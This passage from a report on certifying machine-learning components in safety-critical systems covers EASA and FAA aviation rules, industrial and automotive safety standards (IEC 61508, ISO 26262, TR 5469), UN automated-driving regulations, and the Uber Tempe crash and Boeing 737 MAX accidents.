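Robustness means both that the model gives nearly the same answer when its input changes slightly and that the training algorithm produces a similar model when the training data changes slightly. The developers of the landing system could test the algorithm by retraining the network without one airport's data and comparing the two versions. If their answers differ for many runways, the original result may depend heavily on chance.

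### The state of the rules in December 2026

EASA is now turning its guidance into formal rules. The EU AI Act's duties do not apply directly to aircraft, so its technical requirements must be applied through aviation law. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the rulemaking task, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, from aircraft design to ground handling.

| Document | Content | Status |
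|---|---|---|
| Proposal NPA 2025-07 (10 November 2025) | General requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA had yet to publish its responses in September |
| Second proposal | Application of the general requirements to each area of aviation | Promised for 2026; still to come in September |
| Concept paper, proposed Issue 03 (3 June 2026) | Reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
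| Industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 | Development process for learned components | Draft in early December 2026, due by the end of the month |

*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported a three-month consultation on the first proposal, which covers AI that assists people or works with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA still had to respond to the comments before it could proceed.

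EASA's (2026) proposed Issue 03 completes the series of concept papers in its current roadmap. The paper extends the guidance to operations where the responsible person is far away or absent. It also covers symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and knowledge, and reinforcement learning, which has no fixed dataset to start from, as AMLAS-RL notes.

Industry is writing the detailed standard through a joint committee that the European body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE set up in 2019. Regulators are among its members. The draft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, follows a W-shaped process similar to EASA's and draws on AMLAS. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from the committee's first ballot and a target publication date of June 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) still described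 the standard as a draft in October, and EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* gives 31 December as the new target. The committee plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

The delay matters because applicants need the standard to show how they comply with EASA's rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that EASA's main concern about the standard was whether it would be ready in time. The first edition will also leave out human factors and information security, which EASA's guidance covers. The committee is preparing separate reports on both.

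The first approvals also seem to be taking longer than expected. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected some by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named systems that warn of runway overruns as likely to be approved first, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. But a Dutch study published in July 2026 described AI in cockpits and air traffic control rooms as still in research and development, and EASA mentioned no approved system in its conference paper that September.

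### How the FAA's approach differs

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shares many of EASA's concerns, but it prefers to learn from individual products first, whereas EASA writes general guidance and then applies it to products. The FAA uses a document called an *issue paper* to record how an applicant will deal with a novel problem. Both regulators currently accept only models that have stopped learning before they enter service.

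The FAA's trial case was a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network replaces a slower conventional calculation, and the pilot can ignore its advice, so the function needs only level D. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its data and training, and its test results. The FAA then agreed on a way to show compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper. The case is a useful precedent, but an easy one, because a bad recommendation would do little harm. Cofer, who helped write the comparison of the two regulators, works for Collins.

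The FAA also objects that the draft industry standard concentrates on how developers build a model and too little on what they finally install. It wants applicants to set requirements for the finished model and provide evidence on six characteristics:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- its expected error on new inputs
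- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much its output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the development data covers all valid inputs

The two regulators' approaches overlap. EASA also requires tests of the finished model, and the last item on the FAA's list is about data used in development. They differ mainly in which kind of evidence should count most if the two conflict. If the landing system's developers kept perfect records but the network missed its accuracy target on the aircraft's computer, neither regulator should approve it. Excellent test results would not make up for poor data records either, although the FAA's list might seem more forgiving in that case. Without those records, nobody could tell whether the test images had also been used in training, and if they had, the results would mean little.

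Manufacturers worry most about having to certify the same system with two regulators. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicate certification could make learned components too expensive to develop, and they recommend a common standard and joint pilot projects. A common standard would save their employers money, but it would also let both regulators learn from the same failures.

### Why the method stops at level C

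EASA initially excludes learned components from levels A and B, on the grounds that the industry has little operating experience with machine learning and no accepted assurance methods for these levels. The draft industry standard has the same limit.

The flight time needed to demonstrate reliability supports this caution. By the 3/λ rule, showing with 95% confidence that a function meets its failure limit would take 3,000 failure-free flight hours at level D and 300,000 at level C. A hundred airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year could log the 300,000 hours in one year, but they would need 100 years for level B and 10,000 years for level A. Regulators trust conventional development processes at these levels because those processes have a long record. Learning assurance is too new to have such a record, and nobody yet knows how a well-documented training process relates to very rare failures.

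EASA also refuses to lower the assurance level of a learned component merely because it is one part of a larger system. This may be a problem for designs like the runway-sign reader, which reaches level C by having two level D networks check each other. Its developers can argue that their claim depends on the differences between the networks, but EASA might still require level C evidence for each.

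The method therefore covers many useful warnings and recommendations, but not functions such as flight control, where a failure could destroy the aircraft.

### Ethics questions in an airworthiness approval

*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists the ethics objectives. The applicant must carry out a general ethics assessment and consider emotional attachment, personal data, unfair bias, effects on society and the environment, the new skills staff will need, and the loss of existing skills. Some objectives apply from level 1 and others only from level 2.

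An airworthiness engineer could object that most of this has nothing to do with aircraft safety. Engineers who assess engines and software have no special knowledge of privacy law, and studying a pilot's attachment to a landing display leaves them less time to study the display's failure modes. EASA asks in its roadmap how to bring ethics into oversight, so it evidently doesn't consider the matter settled.

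However, some of these questions do concern hazards. Another of EASA's examples is a system that suggests radio frequencies to pilots. If it works by listening to air traffic controllers, it could make more mistakes with some accents than others. This would be both an unfair bias and a safety failure that depends on the speaker. Lost skills can also be a hazard, because a pilot who has relied on landing guidance for years may land badly when it fails.

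A sensible test is whether a bad answer could contribute to an accident. Bias in performance, over-reliance and loss of skill all meet this test and should be assessed as rigorously as any other hazard. EASA has gone partly in this direction by moving over-reliance from ethics to human factors, where experiments with pilots can provide evidence. Privacy mostly fails the test, and data protection authorities are better placed to judge it. Environmental effects also fail it, but they belong in EASA's work because environmental protection is already part of its legal remit.

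### A Dutch framework for accountability and liability

Certification comes late in a project, when changing the design is expensive. In *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) propose assessing the design much earlier and more broadly. Their framework covers ten areas: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, and social and environmental sustainability.

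The designers choose critical scenarios and assess the system's performance in each area through a seven-step cycle. They rate the results as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, consider uncertainties and conflicts between areas, and then either change the design or develop it further. The framework excludes generative AI and systems that keep adapting.

Stroeve and colleagues argue that ordinary hazard analysis yields assurance levels and requirements, but doesn't show in detail whether people and machines will work together safely. They illustrate their approach with an assistant that helps air traffic controllers sequence aircraft. Even if its network passed every step of learning assurance, a busy controller might misread its advice, or two controllers might each assume the other had checked it. Only an assessment that includes the controllers is likely to find such problems.

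The framework also treats accountability, responsibility and liability separately. Accountability covers audit and redress, as in ALTAI, and also requires designers to record their compromises. Responsibility requires that every decision be traceable to a person or organisation. For example, the assistant might place a small aircraft too close behind a large one, and the small aircraft might lose control in the turbulence after the controller accepts the sequence. The controller made the decision, but the developer shaped it, and the employer may have set traffic targets that left no time to check. If the designers discuss this case early, they can still add a warning, a log of rejected options or more time for the controller.

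The evidence for the framework is still limited. Stroeve and colleagues applied it to a research prototype, and they describe their insights as qualitative and the example as a first step towards empirical validation. Under the rating scale, designers could accept a merely "tolerable" result on safety in exchange for gains in efficiency. The tiered certificate that Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose has the same weakness.

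## Industrial, rail and road safety standards extended to AI

Aviation regulators write their own guidance on machine learning. Makers of factory robots, chemical plants, trains and cars rely more on a family of engineering standards based on IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the functional safety of electrical and programmable equipment. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. *AI at work* (2021), a study of standards for AI in the workplace, lists IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 for machinery and IEC 61511 for the process industry among the standards derived from it. ISO 26262 adapts the same approach to cars.

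### IEC 61508 and its integrity levels

The standard is built around the *safety function*, an action that keeps equipment in a safe state or brings it to one, such as stopping a robot arm when somebody comes within reach. Engineers estimate the risk without the function, compare it with the tolerable risk, and assign the function a higher safety integrity level when the gap is larger.

| Level | Rarely used functions: chance of failing on demand | Frequent or continuous functions: dangerous failures per hour |
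|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

The first column of limits is for functions needed no more than once a year, such as a shutdown valve in a chemical plant. A robot's protective stop is needed far more often, so its limit is set per hour.

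Suppose the robot's stop needs SIL 2, a common level for industrial robots, and a neural network has to detect the person. If somebody comes within reach once an hour and every miss is dangerous, the network may miss at most one approach in a million. By the 3/λ rule, supporting that limit would take 3 million independent approaches without a miss. A hundred robots, each running 6,000 hours a year, would need five years to record that many.

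Engineers do not normally test software this way. As in aviation, they calculate failure rates only for hardware and rely on rigorous development for software. IEC 61508 has tables that give a recommendation for each software technique at each level. One row recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. That row covers programs that repair their own errors during operation, so it does not determine whether a neural network may be used to recognise people. The tables also do not include a set of methods for training neural networks.

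### How ISO 26262 grades risk in cars

A car has a driver who can sometimes prevent the accident, and ISO 26262 takes this into account. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E1 (very rare driving situations) to E4 (situations that make up more than a tenth of driving time).
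- Controllability runs from C1 (nearly every driver could avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than nine in ten could).

The standard gives the level in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. The level then passes from the hazard to the safety goal that addresses it, and from there to the requirements.

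SMIRK's developers rated severity and controllability but published no exposure ratings or ASILs. A reader can estimate these with some assumptions. Ghost braking has high severity (say S2) and very low controllability (C3), and drivers often have another car behind them (E4). These ratings add up to 9, or ASIL C. A missed pedestrian is more severe (S3), but an attentive driver can usually brake (C1). If pedestrians step into the road in a moderate share of driving situations (E3), the total is 7, or ASIL A.

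The second result depends heavily on having a driver. Without one, missing a pedestrian would be rated C3 instead of C1, and ASIL C instead of ASIL A, even though the network would be no worse.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines what the standard would require of machine-learned software. It concentrates on Part 6, which covers software development and marks each method as highly recommended, recommended or neither at each automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Salay and colleagues found that many of these methods assume a programmer has written the code in a conventional language. For instance, Part 6 discourages recursion and unconditional jumps and requires variables to be initialized. The short program that runs a neural network can follow all these rules regardless of what the network has learned.

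Methods that work outside a component fit much better, because an engineer can check that an output lies in a plausible range, add an independent backup or let the system degrade gracefully without knowing how the component produces its outputs. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 state the purpose of each method, so that developers of learned components could achieve it by other means. They also advised against training one network to handle everything from camera input to steering, because the standard relies on dividing a system into parts with their own requirements. Their analysis predates the standard's second edition, published in 2018, which also added no method for machine learning.

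### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a camera-based system can brake for a shadow even when its hardware and software work as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards under the name *safety of the intended functionality*. It applies to functions that are inadequate for the situations in which they operate, and to misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen.

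Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun behind a tall road sign, that turn a design weakness into dangerous behaviour. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They address known hazardous scenarios by improving the function or restricting its use. They search for unknown ones using simulation, track tests and driving, until they can argue that the remaining risk meets a criterion they set in advance. The standard allows for learned components, whose errors mostly come from such design weaknesses, but it contains little detail on how to train them.

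ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives more of that detail for road vehicles. It connects errors in an AI component to both older car standards and covers safety requirements, datasets, the choice of model, testing, the safety argument and monitoring after sale. A company trying to stop its software from braking for pedestrians who aren't there would find guidance on specifying images without pedestrians, which took the SMIRK team a lot of effort, but no acceptable number of false detections. The document is a publicly available specification, a provisional form that ISO must convert into a full standard or withdraw within six years.

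*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, as a guide to developing safety cases for fully automated vehicles. The standard contains long lists of topics that the finished safety case must address, but the maker may use any engineering methods it can defend. AMLAS can provide the part of the case that concerns a learned component.

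Chance and colleagues raise a difficulty that affects most of these documents. Conventional standards assume that engineers can state all the requirements before a system goes into operation, and then design, build and test it in that order. A system that changes through experience does not follow this sequence, so Chance and colleagues call for assurance that continues at runtime.

### TR 5469 and three uses of a network

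The industrial counterpart is ISO/IEC TR 5469, which appeared in January 2024. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers to develop safety functions. Its main contribution is a classification on two scales. The first concerns use:

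| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside such a system, for instance on diagnostics, but cannot make its decisions |
| B1 | Serves only during development, and the function it helps to create can involve automated AI decisions |
| B2 | Serves only during development, with no such decisions |
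| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Lies outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two sufficiently |

The second scale classifies the technology by how far existing safety standards cover it. Engineers can develop and review class I technology fully under those standards. A very small decision tree might qualify, since a reviewer can read every branch. The standards cover class II only partly, so developers need to identify the properties the component must have and find methods that provide evidence of each. For class III, developers have no such way to make up for the gaps in the standards.

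A network that stops a robot near a person belongs at level A1, because a person depends on its decision. It is probably class II if the factory has a well-defined layout, lighting and range of work clothes. TR 5469 divides machine learning into acquiring data, deriving a model from it and producing outputs, and the developers would have to justify their evidence for each stage. In *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a presentation on the report, Mariani (2023) breaks this down into practical questions: what counts as a correct output, over what range of inputs the developers will test the network, and whether they should measure errors by pixel, image, sequence or dataset. For the robot, the sequence matters most, since a person missed in one image may still be safe if the network finds them in the next.

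An easier option for the manufacturer is to use a conventional laser scanner as the safety function and let the network slow the arm earlier, when a person is still some distance away. If the scanner stops the arm in time whatever the network does, the network moves to level C or D. But the scanner also stops the arm for a trolley, and the ability to tell a trolley from a person may have been the reason for buying the network.

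*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that helps operators understand how escaped hydrogen will spread. The paper places the system at level D only because a separate emergency shutdown, with conventional safety logic, performs the safety function. This level allows designers to apply existing risk-reduction measures and even update the model during operation. However, the system must stay separate from the plant's safeguards. If the plant's safety analysis also relied on an operator to evacuate the room, and the operator relied on the prediction, the system could affect a safeguard.

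Protective relays might disconnect an overloaded line whatever the grid company's switching adviser recommends, but bad advice would make them act more often, which is a level C effect. Suppose a protective function fails once in 100 demands. With one demand every ten years, the dangerous event occurs about once in 1,000 years. If bad advice raises the rate to one demand a year, the same relays allow the event about once a century. Engineers assessing a level C system therefore have to estimate these extra demands. The repair crew's safeguard may be the staff who check each recommendation, and those staff cannot count as independent of the adviser if they have come to rely on it.

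A network that writes test cases for the robot's conventional stopping software fits level B2. It never runs in the factory, and its mistakes can leave an existing error in the software undiscovered but cannot introduce a new one. IEC 61508 has a category for such tools and requires developers to assess how much they rely on the tool and how it could fail. A sensible team would link each test to a requirement, measure what the tests cover, and plant known faults to see whether the tests find them. A network that wrote the stopping software itself would need much stronger evidence, since its errors could end up in the robot.

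### The "4+1" principles for software safety

Classification tells engineers which evidence they need, but a more basic question is whether the reasoning behind software safety survives the move to learned components. In 2013, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly at the University of York reduced that reasoning to four principles and a further one that applies to all of them:

1. Developers define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards.
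2. They preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down into more detailed ones.
3. They show that the software satisfies the requirements.
4. They identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the design itself introduces.

The "+1" is that confidence in all this must match the software's contribution to the risk.

The first principle applies to AI unchanged. SMIRK's developers could identify missed pedestrians and ghost braking as hazards before training any model. A team that doesn't identify hazards first has no basis for choosing its accuracy targets.

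The second is still a valid aim but is harder to follow, because engineers can check the steps only as far as the requirements on the model and its data. In SMIRK, some of the intent disappeared even before that point, when "brake only for pedestrians" became "reject images that do not resemble the training data".

The kind of evidence needed changes most for the third principle. Developers could check a network against every entry in the collision-avoidance tables, but they can check a camera network only on a sample of its possible inputs.

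The fourth becomes more important because training can introduce unintended behaviour. For example, SMIRK's safety cage apparently treated a road worker's clothes as an anomaly. Counting the misses for each pedestrian reveals this problem, which a code review would not have found.

Engineers currently know less about how to apply the "+1" principle than the others. They can test more, collect more data and keep better records for a more dangerous function, but there is no accepted scale for how much of each is enough for SIL 2 or ASIL C. The European aviation regulator has the same problem, so it initially stops at level C.

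### A railway proposal that joins the two traditions

Ladj and Boussif (2025), in *Towards AI trustworthiness assessment framework for railway applications*, suggest extending rail risk assessment to the concerns of trustworthy AI. The rail standard EN 50126 already applies one process to safety, reliability, availability and maintainability by widening its definition of risk. Ladj and Boussif would widen the definition again to include harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

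The framework has four levels. For a train that detects obstacles on the track, the railway company would manage data and trustworthiness across the organisation. At the application level, a team would identify what could go wrong on a real line, drawing on existing catalogues of AI risks. The team would turn its measures against those risks into requirements on the recognition component, and then into requirements on the model and its data. Findings at lower levels would also inform the higher ones, so a weakness in the model could change the analysis of the whole train.

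The proposal avoids one weakness of general checklists because each trustworthiness requirement has to start from a risk in a particular railway application. It also allows for links that are not one to one. Robustness and explainability may both support safety, while explainability also supports transparency. Tracing these links is more laborious than giving each quality its own score, but it shows more accurately how the qualities are related.

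Ladj and Boussif leave the hardest part, the criteria for accepting a risk, to later work. European rail rules allow a company to justify a risk by following an established code of practice, by comparison with a similar system already in use, or by an explicit estimate. For obstacle detection by a neural network, the first two may not be available, since no settled code exists and few comparable trains run. The company would then need an explicit estimate, which is difficult to make for learned components. Widening the definition of risk adds another problem, because an acceptable rate of collisions does not help a company decide how much loss of privacy is acceptable. Ladj and Boussif have not yet tested the framework on a railway application, nor have they decided whether it belongs in the safety management system or beside it.

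### UN rules for automated driving

Road vehicles now have a legal text centred on a safety case. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) compares. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and they recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether and how to use it.

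The new global rules for driverless vehicles cover systems that can perform the whole driving task within their operational design domain, even if a driver must take over on request. They do not cover driver assistance systems such as SMIRK. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test environments, recorded driving data and continuous monitoring after sale. An authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case.

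The binding regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News expected its entry into force to take about a month, but the legal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect when that period ends unless more than a fifth of them object. This matches the January 2027 date a UN official gave in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The EU has had its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

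The rules set a qualitative standard that requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers explain how they interpret this benchmark and does not presume that any one approach is better. Road tests alone could hardly show that a system meets it. Driving in the United States results in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so providing evidence that a system matches even this average would take about 250 million miles without a death. A careful driver is safer than the average, which includes drunk and exhausted drivers.

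GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces reports of the UN sessions, records the Japanese co-chair's explanation that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This suits a technology that must handle endless different situations, but it relies heavily on the reviewer's judgement. Because approvals are mutually recognised, a weak review in one country could put a car on roads in many others. China plans to add more detailed provisions of its own. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), welcomes the rules but regards them as the beginning of a framework, not definitive validation of the technology.

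### Can an assessor certify against guidance?

An assessor who has to accept or reject the robot's network cannot certify it against TR 5469, because a technical report provides information and sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report unchanged as an Indian Standard, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), in June 2024, so the Indian version sets no requirements either. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists documents on bias, ethical concerns and the robustness of neural networks, and these also include many technical reports.

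A successor to the original report, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being developed as a technical specification, which can contain requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024. The ballot on a committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The series appeared to be still unpublished in early December. The scope that BSI, the British standards body, gives for the series matches that of the original report.

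The objection is weaker when applied to the documents as a set. An assessor can already certify the conventional scanner under IEC 61508 or the machinery standards derived from it, and use TR 5469 to examine whether the network could interfere with the scanner. This covers many practical uses at levels C and D. An assessor can also reject a safety case when the standard sets no numerical threshold, for instance if the manufacturer claims that the network works for everyone in the factory but never tested it on anyone wearing a reflective jacket.

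Neither reply helps much at level A1, where the network is itself the safeguard. IEC 61508 sets a target, which for SIL 2 is at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, and TR 5469 lists useful methods. But the assessor has no agreed reason to believe that a network developed with those methods meets that target. Requirements in TS 22440 could make assessments more consistent, and would let an assessor reject a developer who skipped a step. They would support a claim of SIL 2 only if experience with such networks showed that following the steps keeps dangerous failures that rare.

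## The Uber crash in Tempe and the Boeing 737 MAX

Official investigators have examined in detail two cases that test both trustworthy-AI assessment and safety certification. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car relied partly on machine learning, and nobody had certified its driving system. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed. The FAA had fully approved the aircraft type, and the flight-control function that forced the noses down used no machine learning.

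### Six seconds in Tempe

The pedestrian, a 49-year-old woman, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, and one employee, the safety driver, sat at the wheel. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until impact, but never identified her as a pedestrian.

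| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Standing still |
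| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The changing labels did so much damage because the system was designed to discard an object's past positions whenever its label changed. It predicted where an object would go by combining those positions with the usual goal of that kind of object, such as following a lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the system treated it as standing still. The sensors had recorded the woman moving across the road the whole time, but the system repeatedly discarded that record when her label changed.

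Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the system did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road outside a marked crossing. It could still predict such a path from their movement if it kept identifying them as pedestrians. Uber knew people cross in such places, since it used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its safety drivers to watch for them.

The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. During that second it was supposed to check the hazard while the safety driver took over, but it gave her no warning. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. SMIRK's developers similarly considered ghost braking a worse problem than missed pedestrians, because they too counted on a driver to deal with the misses. After the delay, Uber's system would brake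 hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so the system sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown before the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

Besides the delay, Uber limited how abruptly the car could brake. Deceleration could increase by at most 5 m/s² per second, up to a maximum of 7 m/s². The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began. If it had started braking at once within those limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 56 km/h. With the looser limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 37 km/h. Both figures ignore the extra time she would have had to move. Removing the delay alone would therefore have achieved little, and the system needed to recognise the danger earlier.

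The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the collision or reduced its speed. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors, but the British organisation Thatcham Research reconstructed the crash on a test track and also found that the standard car avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

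### The safety driver and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent about a third of the time looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the pedestrian or at least hit her at a lower speed.

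But she had also completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and people are very poor at watching for the rare failures of a machine that usually works. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. Cameras filmed the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. In the checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule on phones.

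Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people. It had a list of core values but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing, and the federal government's safety self-assessments were voluntary. The NTSB named Uber's inadequate safety culture and the state's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, which drugs may have influenced.

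### What a checklist or a certifier might have found in Tempe

The comparison is this report's analysis, not a finding of the investigators, who did not consider how ALTAI or a certification body would have judged the car.

A team that took ALTAI's questions on over-reliance and human oversight seriously would have asked what happens when the person at the wheel stops paying attention, which was the probable cause of the crash. Uber could still have given respectable answers, since it banned phones, ran a three-week training course and had a camera in every car. But hardly anyone checked the recordings, and a self-assessment might not have revealed that.

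A certifier would have started from the hazards. On city streets, hitting a pedestrian who crosses outside a crosswalk is one of the first a team would list, and the maker would have needed a requirement for it and test results. The maker would also have had to justify delaying the braking and disabling Volvo's system, since both decisions relied on an attentive driver. In the estimate for SMIRK under ISO 26262, a missed pedestrian rose from ASIL A to ASIL C once nobody could be expected to brake. An assessor who saw how often Uber's drivers looked at their phones would have had good reason to reject the lower grade.

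However, certification normally applies to products before sale, and the Uber car was a prototype. It needed a review before it went on public roads. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require applications that include a plan for managing crashes and inattention, and have experts evaluate them.

Both approaches could have missed the discarded positions. Path prediction worked when the labels were stable, so an engineer who tested it that way, or who only measured how many images the classifier labelled correctly, would not have found the fault. It appeared only when the labels kept changing, which is most likely with something ambiguous, such as a person pushing a bicycle. A list of test cases with one section on pedestrians and another on cyclists could easily omit that case. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash.

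After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. In the company's own simulation, the new software identified the woman from 88 metres away and braked more than four seconds before the original impact.

### How one sensor could push the nose down

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down when the *angle of attack* (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) exceeded a threshold.

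The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used the reading from only one. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS worked only while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

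On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees too high. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash" (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found the sensor was a badly calibrated replacement. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time until the last few, when they did not correct enough. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

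On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew apparently used the correct switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance. They seem to have reconnected the motor about half a minute before impact, and MCAS activated once more. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

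### A "major" hazard and an ideal pilot

Boeing had rated the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake as "major", a class of failure that aviation practice allows up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. It based the rating on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it at once without exceptional skill or strength, and follow a procedure they knew by heart if it continued. Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, reports that Indonesian investigators criticised the assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds.

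Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabiliser without simulating the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore had only one problem to solve. In the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB compared the two accident crews with the crew that had safely landed the Lion Air aircraft the evening before it crashed. All three crews reacted differently, and none reacted as Boeing had assumed.

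Boeing also extended MCAS to lower speeds during development and raised its maximum command to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement, according to the Indonesian conclusions that AirInsight quotes. Boeing's pilots reassessed the hazard in the simulator after the change in 2016 and left its rating unchanged.

The rating determined how closely engineers had to examine the failure. AirInsight also quotes the finding that a "major" rating did not require Boeing to analyse it more rigorously. If Boeing had rated the hazard catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor, because aviation rules prohibit designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe.

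### Approval work by the maker's own staff

US law lets the FAA delegate certification tasks to qualified people outside the agency, which does not have enough staff to check everything itself. In 2009, the FAA authorised Boeing to choose employees who would decide, on the agency's behalf, whether parts of a design complied with the rules. At one aircraft maker, such delegates made about 90% of the compliance decisions for a new design.

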